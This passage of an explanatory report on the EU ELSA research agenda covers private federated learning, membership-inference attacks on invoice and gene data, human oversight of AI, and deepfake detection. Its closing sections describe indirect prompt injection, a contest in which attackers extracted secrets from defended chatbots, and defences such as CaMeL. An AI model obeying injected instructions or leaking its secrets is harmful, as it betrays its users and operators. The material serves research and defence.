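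The exact calculation needs far more computation as the number of firms grows. Ten firms form 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, and each group needs its own trained model. Besides accuracy, there are also privacy, fairness and communication overhead to measure, and participants may want different levels of privacy.

### Whose privacy does an invoice model protect?

In ELSA's document use case, companies want a shared model to answer questions about invoices, such as the amount due or the supplier's address. Invoices contain bank details, prices and customer names that a competitor might want. *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* (Tito, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces PFL-DocVQA, a dataset for this task built from real invoices in public archives. It has 336,842 questions and answers about 37,669 documents from 6,574 suppliers. The dataset divides the training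 documents among ten simulated companies, each with its own set of about 400 suppliers.

Anyone applying differential privacy here must first decide what "one person's data" means. Hiding a single document gives a supplier weak protection, because its other invoices carry the same name, logo and tax number. Privacy losses add up across documents, so if a supplier has ten documents, each with a budget of ε = 1, the budget for the whole supplier can be as high as 10. The upper limit on an attacker's certainty then rises from 73 percent to more than 99.99 percent.

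Tito and colleagues therefore protected each supplier as a whole. This is harder than protecting single documents, since the noise must mask a supplier's combined influence on the model, and the 24,900 training documents count as only about 4,100 units. The guarantee also depends on each supplier dealing with only one company. Real suppliers invoice many customers, and Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues (2024), in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, note that such cases need more advanced privacy accounting and a way to detect shared suppliers.

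### What the invoice model remembered

To test for memorisation, Tito and colleagues blurred the supplier's name in the image, deleted it from the text and asked the model for it. A model trained without privacy protection gave the correct name for 3.6 percent of the suppliers in its training data, against 0.2 percent of the others. For email addresses of suppliers in the training data, the rate was 13 percent. They also asked for tax numbers on invoices that didn't contain any, from suppliers outside the training data. The most common answer, given 280 times, was the tax number of Airborne Express, a supplier in the training data. With differential privacy at ε = 8, correct answers about hidden names and emails fell almost to zero.

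They then tried to infer which suppliers had been in the training data, using invoices that the model had never seen. One attacker knew only whether the model's answers were right. The other also knew the model's confidence, had access to the original model and knew, for 15 percent of the suppliers, whether they had been in the training data. The attack figures below cover suppliers with more than ten test questions.

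| Training | Questions answered correctly | First attacker's accuracy | Second attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 81.8% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Federated | 79.3% | 61.4% | 62.1% |
| Federated, ε = 8 | 58.6% | 61.5% | 56.4% |
| Federated, ε = 4 | 53.7% | 61.4% | 56.9% |
| Federated, ε = 1 | 50.6% | 60.0% | 54.7% |

Federated learning reduced accuracy only slightly, while differential privacy reduced it by more than 20 percentage points. The model answered 38.4 percent of questions correctly without training on invoices, so training helped somewhat even under the strictest privacy budget.

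Tito and colleagues conclude that differential privacy effectively reduces leakage. The memorisation tests and the second attacker's results support this, but the first attacker did almost as well against the private federated models as against the ordinary one. Some of that success may not come from memorisation, for instance if the training suppliers in this small test group happened to have clearer invoices.

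### The NeurIPS competition

ELSA's researchers turned the dataset into a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2023. The maximum score is 1, and answers with small spelling errors get partial credit.

The first track rewarded teams for sending less data between the companies and the server, as long as the score stayed within 5 percent of the organisers' baseline. The baseline sent 44.65 gigabytes. The winners, from Carnegie Mellon University, sent 0.38 gigabytes, 99 percent less, and their test score fell only from 0.887 to 0.857. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's large tables of parameters and trains small additions to them. For a table of 768 by 768 numbers, they trained two smaller tables of 768 by 6, or 9,216 numbers instead of 589,824. In further experiments, they cut the data sent to 7.7 megabytes by using one company per round, more local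 training and coarser rounding of the numbers.

The second track fixed the privacy budget and rewarded accuracy, as the agenda had proposed. These are the scores at each budget, with δ = 1 in 100,000, together with those from the dataset paper:

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (winner) | 0.585 | 0.612 | 0.623 |
| DP-CLGECL (runner-up) | 0.572 | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.483 | 0.502 | 0.513 |
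| Tito and colleagues | 0.575 | 0.619 | 0.658 |

LoRA helps with privacy because it trains fewer parameters, and every trained parameter receives noise. Training a hundredth of the parameters cuts the overall size of the noise to a tenth. LoRA also let the winners, from Ashoka University in India, run 30 rounds instead of five without sending more data. The runners-up used a method that stops the companies' models from drifting apart. Tito and colleagues used a plain method, with ten rounds and every supplier of each selected company, and did better than both teams at the two looser privacy budgets. The settings seem to matter about as much as the choice of method. The private scores are far below the 0.887 of ordinary federated learning.

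In the Carnegie Mellon team's experiments, training on one company's data alone gave a score of about 0.83, against 0.87 for the baseline with all ten companies. A company with more than 2,000 labelled invoices would therefore gain little from joining, and would lose a great deal if the shared model had to be private. Smaller firms have more to gain, but the competition didn't test them.

### Health data and synthetic patients

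Health researchers can use a secure processing environment as an alternative to sharing data. Approved researchers analyse lightly modified patient records inside a protected computer system and may take out only anonymous results. The European Health Data Space, which was still in development when ELSA wrote its agenda, became law in 2025 and makes these environments the standard route for research across the EU. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit. Under the law, this will start in March 2029 for most kinds of data and in March 2031 for genetic data.

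Moving patient records from several countries into one environment adds risk and may break national rules, so the ELSA Strategic Research Agenda proposes federated learning with differential privacy for joint studies. It also proposes private synthetic data, which could spare researchers the slow process of applying for access to real records. A generator learns statistical patterns from real patient records and produces artificial ones. If the generator is differentially private, its privacy guarantee covers every later use of the artificial records.

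But researchers can't analyse these records as if they were real. Suppose 310 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a mutation, privacy noise changes the share from 31 to 32 percent, and the generator produces a million artificial patients. A standard formula treats these as a million independent observations and gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 31.9 to 32.1 percent. But the extra records contain no new information about real people. The original 1,000 patients justify only an interval of about 28 to 34 percent, and the noise should make it wider.

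In 2023, Ossi Räisä, Antti Honkela and colleagues presented a generator that accounts for the noise and produces several synthetic datasets. The analyst uses the differences among them to estimate the true uncertainty. In 2024, Räisä, Joonas Jälkö and Honkela proved that a similar approach works for Bayesian analysis if the synthetic datasets are large enough and the analyst's model is compatible with the generator's. The 2023 method was for tables of categories such as sex or diagnosis. Gene activity is harder to handle because it involves hundreds of continuous measurements.

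### The Health Privacy Challenge

In 2025 and 2026, ELSA tested synthetic gene data in a contest at CAMDA, an annual conference on analysing large biological datasets. "Blue" teams built generators, and "red" teams attacked their output with membership inference. The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas and covered the activity of 978 genes in 1,089 breast cancer patients and in 4,323 patients with ten types of cancer. A separate track used 1.26 million blood cells from 981 donors.

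In the first year, Kreuer and Ouaari entered NoisyDiffusion, a generator that turns random noise into gene profiles step by step and adds privacy noise during training. *Privacy Preserving Synthetic Gene Expression Data Generation* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on NoisyDiffusion's artificial patients identified the type of cancer with 96.9 percent accuracy. Attacks did little better than guessing, but they did about as badly against a simple statistical generator, so the result may reflect the weakness of the attacks more than NoisyDiffusion's protection.

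*Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data* (Tucker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attack, this one on a generator without differential privacy. The attack used only the generator's artificial patients and a reference group of 824 real people outside the training data. The researchers measured each candidate's distance to the nearest artificial patient and to the nearest person in the reference group. A candidate much closer to an artificial patient was probably in the training data.

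The attack identified 38 percent of the training patients at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of outsiders. The share rose to 60 percent when Tucker and colleagues removed the 100 strongest patterns in the data, which mostly reflect the type of cancer, so that the comparison used what was peculiar to each patient. Selecting genes by their known biological roles made the attack less effective, probably because such genes reflect what patients have in common. The improvement to 60 percent comes from a single random split of the data, and it disappeared for the breast cancer patients, who had no separate reference group.

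The danger also depends on how many outsiders the attacker tests along with the training patients. If the attacker tests 1,000 of each, the attack would flag about 600 patients and 10 outsiders, so almost every flag would be correct. With 99,000 outsiders, it would flag the same 600 patients but also 990 outsiders, so most flags would be wrong.

### Proofs and attacks

A proof gives an upper bound on leakage, while an attack gives only a lower bound because someone may later find a better attack. With δ = 0, an attack that flags 1 percent of outsiders can find at most e^ε percent of the members. A generator with ε = 1 would therefore have limited Tucker and colleagues to finding 2.7 percent of the members instead of 60 percent. Another generator in the challenge has ε = 10, where the bound exceeds 100 percent and so rules out no attack of this kind. Finding out how much that generator leaks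 in practice requires attacking it, which Tucker and colleagues left for future work.

Privacy auditing uses attacks to expose false privacy claims. Finding 60 percent of members at a 1 percent false alarm rate implies a privacy budget ε of at least ln(60), or about 4.1, apart from sampling error. If the generator's developers had claimed ε = 1, the attack would have shown that their proof or their code was wrong.

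Such errors matter because a bug in the clipping or the noise can invalidate the privacy guarantee even when the proof is correct. In the NeurIPS competition, several organisers separately checked each private entry's proof and source code. The organisers ran no attacks, and Tobaben and colleagues admit that manual checks would not scale to a large contest. They recommend audits as a supplement rather than a replacement, because an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that a method is private.

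### Language models

Large language models raise the same problems on a larger scale. They can repeat passages of their training data word for word, and ELSA's editors advise people to assume, as a first approximation, that a model has memorised everything it was trained on. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes an attack that looks for memorised text by tracking the model's uncertainty from word to word. A sudden drop in uncertainty suggests that the text was in the training data.

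Private training can't stop a model's host from reading users' prompts, and employees have pasted confidential company documents into ChatGPT. A company can keep its prompts from an outside host by running a model on its own computers. The ELSA Strategic Research Agenda also mentions early work on turning a sensitive prompt into an anonymous one with the same effect.

Developers can fine-tune an existing model on a small sensitive dataset with strong privacy guarantees, as the invoice teams did, but the guarantees cover only the new data. The large collection of web pages that the invoice model had already learned from was not protected. According to the agenda, private pre-training, which would protect that data too, had "so far proven impossible" for very large models at acceptable accuracy.

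Google made progress on this in September 2025 with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε = 2. Google tested for memorisation by prompting the model with the beginnings of training passages, and detected none. It judged the model roughly as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. VaultGemma is also small compared with leading chatbots, so it narrows the agenda's claim but does not refute it.

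Its guarantee has the same weakness as hiding a single invoice. It protects each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so the model should reveal almost nothing that appears in only one passage. A person whose address appears in hundreds of passages has much less protection.

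## Human oversight: robots, deepfakes and language models

The third grand challenge is to keep people in control of AI systems, so that machines, as ELSA's editors put it, "remain our servants and not our masters". Their case for research on understandable models comes down to four steps:

1. A system that can harm people must stay under meaningful human control.
2. People can control a system only if they understand it well enough to notice and correct its mistakes.
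3. Nobody understands deep learning models this well. An engineer can read every parameter without learning why the model gave a particular answer.
4. Nobody can therefore call a system built on such a model safe and secure.

The editors' clearest example comes from privacy law. A chatbot must not give out personal data. If nobody understands it well enough to prove that it never will, its operator may be breaking the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The editors cite complaints about ChatGPT in France and a temporary ban in Italy.

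But differential privacy and randomized smoothing provide provable guarantees even for models that nobody understands. Understanding matters more when nobody can precisely define the desired property, such as fairness in a hiring decision.

Understanding a model is not enough to make it secure either. The malware detector DREBIN is easy to understand, but attackers can also read its weights, which makes it easy to fool.

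### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

The argument also holds only if people who receive an explanation use it well. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human oversight on 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. One group decided alone, a second had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Both models showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

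The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic model and the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model from discriminating. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people also overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases. Random choices would match it about half the time, which suggests that the advice had only a modest influence. Everyone who received a model's advice also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

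A 2023 medical experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did make that comparison. When 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure, a biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop as evidence against explanations, but the explanations did no detectable harm, although they also did not protect the clinicians from the bias.

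People who oversee AI agents have more to check, because agents carry out tasks in many steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. It shows its plan, actions and screenshots, and asks for approval before irreversible steps. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer.

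The researchers then designed a display that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, 12 participants found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate gain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

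Results also vary with the task and the kind of explanation. In the visual reasoning tests of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but which additional information they saw made no significant difference. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in parole decisions. This may be because a fairness explanation directly addresses the fault the overseer is looking for, while an overseer given a list of an agent's steps still has to find the fault.

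The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives two examples of successful human oversight: drivers who took over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations, and British child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. These people had their own evidence. A driver, for example, can see the road without needing an explanation from the car. Access to independent evidence may therefore help an overseer more than an account of the model's reasoning. Most experiments can't show whether this is true in real workplaces because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes, they use artificial tasks.

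### Three ways to make a model understandable

The simplest approach is to explain a finished model. Gaudeul and colleagues used LIME, which makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show that a high income raised an applicant's grade and a poor interview lowered it. The formula can mislead because it approximates the model only near that one case.

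Plamen Angelov's group at Lancaster University, which leads ELSA's oversight programme, prefers models that are interpretable by design. Its prototype methods store typical training examples and classify a new image by how closely it resembles them. In 2020, Eduardo Soares, Angelov and colleagues applied one to 2,482 lung scans from patients with and without COVID-19. A doctor could see which stored scans had led to a diagnosis. The method reached an F1 score of 97.3 percent, but this doesn't show how well it would work on scans from other hospitals.

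Prototype models can also learn from new data by adding examples, without retraining the whole system. But the Lancaster method measured resemblance with features from an ordinary deep network, so the doctor can see that the model rated two scans as similar but not fully why.

Disentangled learning, a less demanding approach, splits a model's behaviour into separate factors that people can recognise and adjust, even if they can't follow the calculation behind each one. ELSA's editors give the example of a face generator with separate controls for hair length and smiling. *Parents and Children* (2023), by researchers in Modena, applies the idea to fake images. It separates features that describe an image's content, such as a boat on a lake, from low-level traces of how a computer made it, so that a detector can use the traces and ignore the content.

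Comparing the three approaches is difficult. The editors concede that a universal measure of interpretability may be impossible unless it involves people, because interpretability depends on human understanding. Automatic measures cover only part of it. Some score how well a model separates factors, but well-separated factors may still mean nothing to a user. Others use "attention", the weight a model gives to each part of its input, which may only correlate with the answer. Tests with people measure human understanding, but they are slow, and their results may not carry over to other users or tasks.

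### Article 14 and the institutions behind it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. According to *Better together*, the main purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The requirement is one of the postponed high-risk rules.

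Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which a person plays an active part, from "effective" oversight, which produces better outcomes. It also cites a 2020 case to show why a formal role is not enough. The UK's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

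The ELSA Strategic Research Agenda likewise argues that technical standards will not make AI safe without legitimate and effective institutions. It questions whether private standards are democratic as well as whether they work. Private bodies write the standards and certify products, although the rules affect people who have no say in them. ELSA's members take part in this system themselves, through a working group on an explainable AI standard at the engineering association IEEE.

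In 2020, Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna argued that voluntary ethics codes were too weak and proposed independent bodies with the power to investigate and punish violations of human rights. Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, later co-led ELSA's report on human oversight. According to CORDIS, ELSA researchers held interviews and workshops to identify the social practices and technical assumptions behind AI certification. This work addresses a gap in the four-step argument. An employee who understands a system perfectly still can't control it if their employer forbids them to intervene.

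### Household robots

In ELSA's robotics use case, a robot helps with tasks in a home or kitchen. It has to keep its distance from people, move slowly near them and anticipate their movements, even while it is still learning. It should follow instructions about how to do a task, such as putting an object on the side of the table where the user normally sits. Before starting, it should explain its plan, for example by signalling that it will go to the shelf, pick up the object and take it to the table.

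These goals can conflict with privacy. The robot has to observe and record a person's habits to know where they normally sit. If many robots send updates to improve a shared model, those updates might also reveal what happens in each home.

Keeping a safe distance depends less on interpretability. KTH's *ELSA Webinar* included a talk by Chris Pek of Delft University of Technology on online verification, which checks a robot's planned movements while it operates. If a person can move at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs half a second to stop, the person can cover 0.8 metres in that time. A checker could therefore block any movement that leaves less than 0.8 metres plus the robot's own stopping distance. This works even if nobody understands how the robot learned to move, as long as the sensors detect the person and the assumed speeds are right. A formula like this can't check whether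 the robot has identified the right place to put the object, so an explanation of its plan is more useful there.

### Detecting deepfakes

The multimedia use case deals with fake images. In *Distinguishing Multimodal DeepFakes from Natural Images*, Baraldi, Cornia and Cucchiara (2023) proposed one contest for entirely artificial images and another for real photographs with altered regions. They planned to compare detectors with human judges, score their explanations, and rerun submitted programs as new image generators appeared. The organisers presented the top entries at DFAD, a workshop in Seattle.

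The Modena group and the Italian company Leonardo also built D3, a dataset of 2.3 million real photographs and 9.2 million artificial images, described in *Contrasting Deepfakes Diffusion via Contrastive Learning and Global-Local Similarities* (Baraldi, Cocchi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers made four artificial images from each photograph's caption, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL and DeepFloyd IF. They varied the images' shapes and file formats so that a detector could not rely on them.

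The researchers used D3 to train CoDE, a small network that learns to place real images close together and far from artificial ones. It compares whole images and small sections, since traces of a generator may appear only in fine detail. They then tried three ways of using CoDE's output to classify images as real or artificial. The second and third columns of results come from a larger test with 12 generators, eight of which were not in the training data.

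| Method | Known generators, all images correct | Unseen generators, fakes caught | Larger test, real images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear boundary between real and fake | 98.0% | 82.5% | 97.3% |
| Label of the most similar training image | 97.3% | 87.8% | 95.3% |
| Model of real images only | 91.2% | 94.7% | 91.9% |

The method that best detected fakes from known generators did worst on new ones, because it had learned to tell real images from the output of four particular programs. The third method depended less on the generator because it learned only what real images look like and flagged anything unusual. The 98 percent score is less impressive than it seems, since the test had four fakes for every real image and a program that called everything fake would have scored 80 percent.

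The third method averaged 81.6 percent on another set of images, half of them real. It scored 91 percent on images from the commercial generator DALL-E 3 but only 54.6 percent on those from an older model, barely better than guessing. None of these tests includes generators from 2025 or 2026.

A human moderator would also have to deal with many false warnings. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploaded images are fake. At the rates in the table, the third method would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 800 real photographs. Nearly nine out of ten warnings would be false, and a moderator who learned to dismiss warnings would miss fakes too.

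### Marking artificial content

Article 50 of the AI Act instead requires generators to label their own output. Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) explains that the article divides the duties between providers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them. Providers must add a machine-readable mark, and deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. These rules took effect in August 2026. A code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to comply, but according to Morais Leitão, the duties bind companies whether or not they sign it.

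ELSA lists an independent expert study on implementing Article 50 as one of its policy contributions. The Commission ordered separate studies for different types of content, and LexisNexis (2025) reported that the Commission would present preliminary findings to companies and experts that September. One of these studies, the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (2026), covers both marking and detection.

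Marking and detection are both necessary because marking depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. The four generators used for D3 are open models, so a forger can run them privately and disable any marking. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that an image is real. Detectors can look for unmarked fakes, but they are less accurate than a reliable mark.

### Data and instructions in language models

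ELSA's agenda attributes the main security problem of language models to their failure to reliably separate data from instructions. Ordinary software can keep the two apart. If a customer enters a database command in the box for their name, a well-written program stores the text without running it. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of words. Because developers train it to follow instructions, it may follow some that appear in the web page.

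In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an assistant will later read, such as an email or a website. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant may follow the hidden instructions, which could tell it to reveal private information. The attacker doesn't need to contact the assistant, and the user may never see the instructions. Researchers at CISPA, including Mario Fritz, demonstrated the problem on Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023.

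The editors doubted that filters could solve the problem of hidden instructions. A filter that is itself a capable language model might follow the instructions, while a simpler one might miss them when they are disguised. Developers could fix individual weaknesses, but the editors compared this to a game of "Whack-A-Mole" and saw no principled solution.

### The 2024 capture-the-flag competition

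Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a contest at the IEEE SaTML security conference that tested such defences. In the first phase, teams tried to stop two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, from revealing a secret in their instructions. They could add further instructions, a conventional program that filtered the output, and a second language model as another filter. The organisers rejected defences that made the models much less useful, because a model can easily keep a secret by refusing every request. In the second phase, teams attacked one another's defences.

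Of 163 registered teams, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 of these. Attackers held 137,063 conversations with the defended models. Only 4 percent of the conversations revealed a secret, but attackers broke every defence at least once. About 32 percent of successful conversations took more than one message, compared with 18 percent of failed ones, so a test limited to single messages would underestimate the danger. The winning teams all used false secrets as decoys, but attackers learned to recognise them.

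The attackers in this contest were the chatbot's own users, so the results don't measure indirect injection. Developers can also avoid this danger by never giving the model the secret. But the contest confirmed the editors' view that defenders can't rely on instructions and filters when attackers can adapt.

### Separating trusted from untrusted text

Newer designs try to enforce the missing separation between instructions and data. StruQ puts them in separate channels and trains the model to obey only the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that this requires retraining and a changed interface, which customers of a closed model may be unable to arrange. The separation also still depends on what the model has learned.

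CaMeL puts the separation outside the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it divides the work between two language models and a conventional program. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Anna the report she requested by email:

1. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan: find Anna's email, identify the report and send it to her.
2. The second model reads the email and returns the report's name. It can't use any tools, so hidden instructions can't make it send anything.
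3. The program carries out the plan, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and checks each action against security rules. It might refuse to send a confidential report outside the company.

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of an undefended system. However, someone has to write CaMeL's security rules, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work. Planning in advance also works poorly for some requests. For example, if a user tells the assistant to do whatever a manager requests in an email, the assistant has to treat the email as an instruction.

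These designs give reason to be somewhat less pessimistic than the agenda. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space without enforcing a separation between them. CaMeL avoids this limit by enforcing the separation in the surrounding software, so some systems now have a principled defence, although the models themselves remain vulnerable.

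Separation also doesn't ensure that the data is true. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that malicious data can corrupt an agent's actions even if the agent ignores every hidden instruction. For example, an assistant that correctly follows a plan to pay an invoice could take a false account number from a forged invoice. A security rule could require the user to approve payments to new accounts, but the user would still have to notice that the number was wrong.
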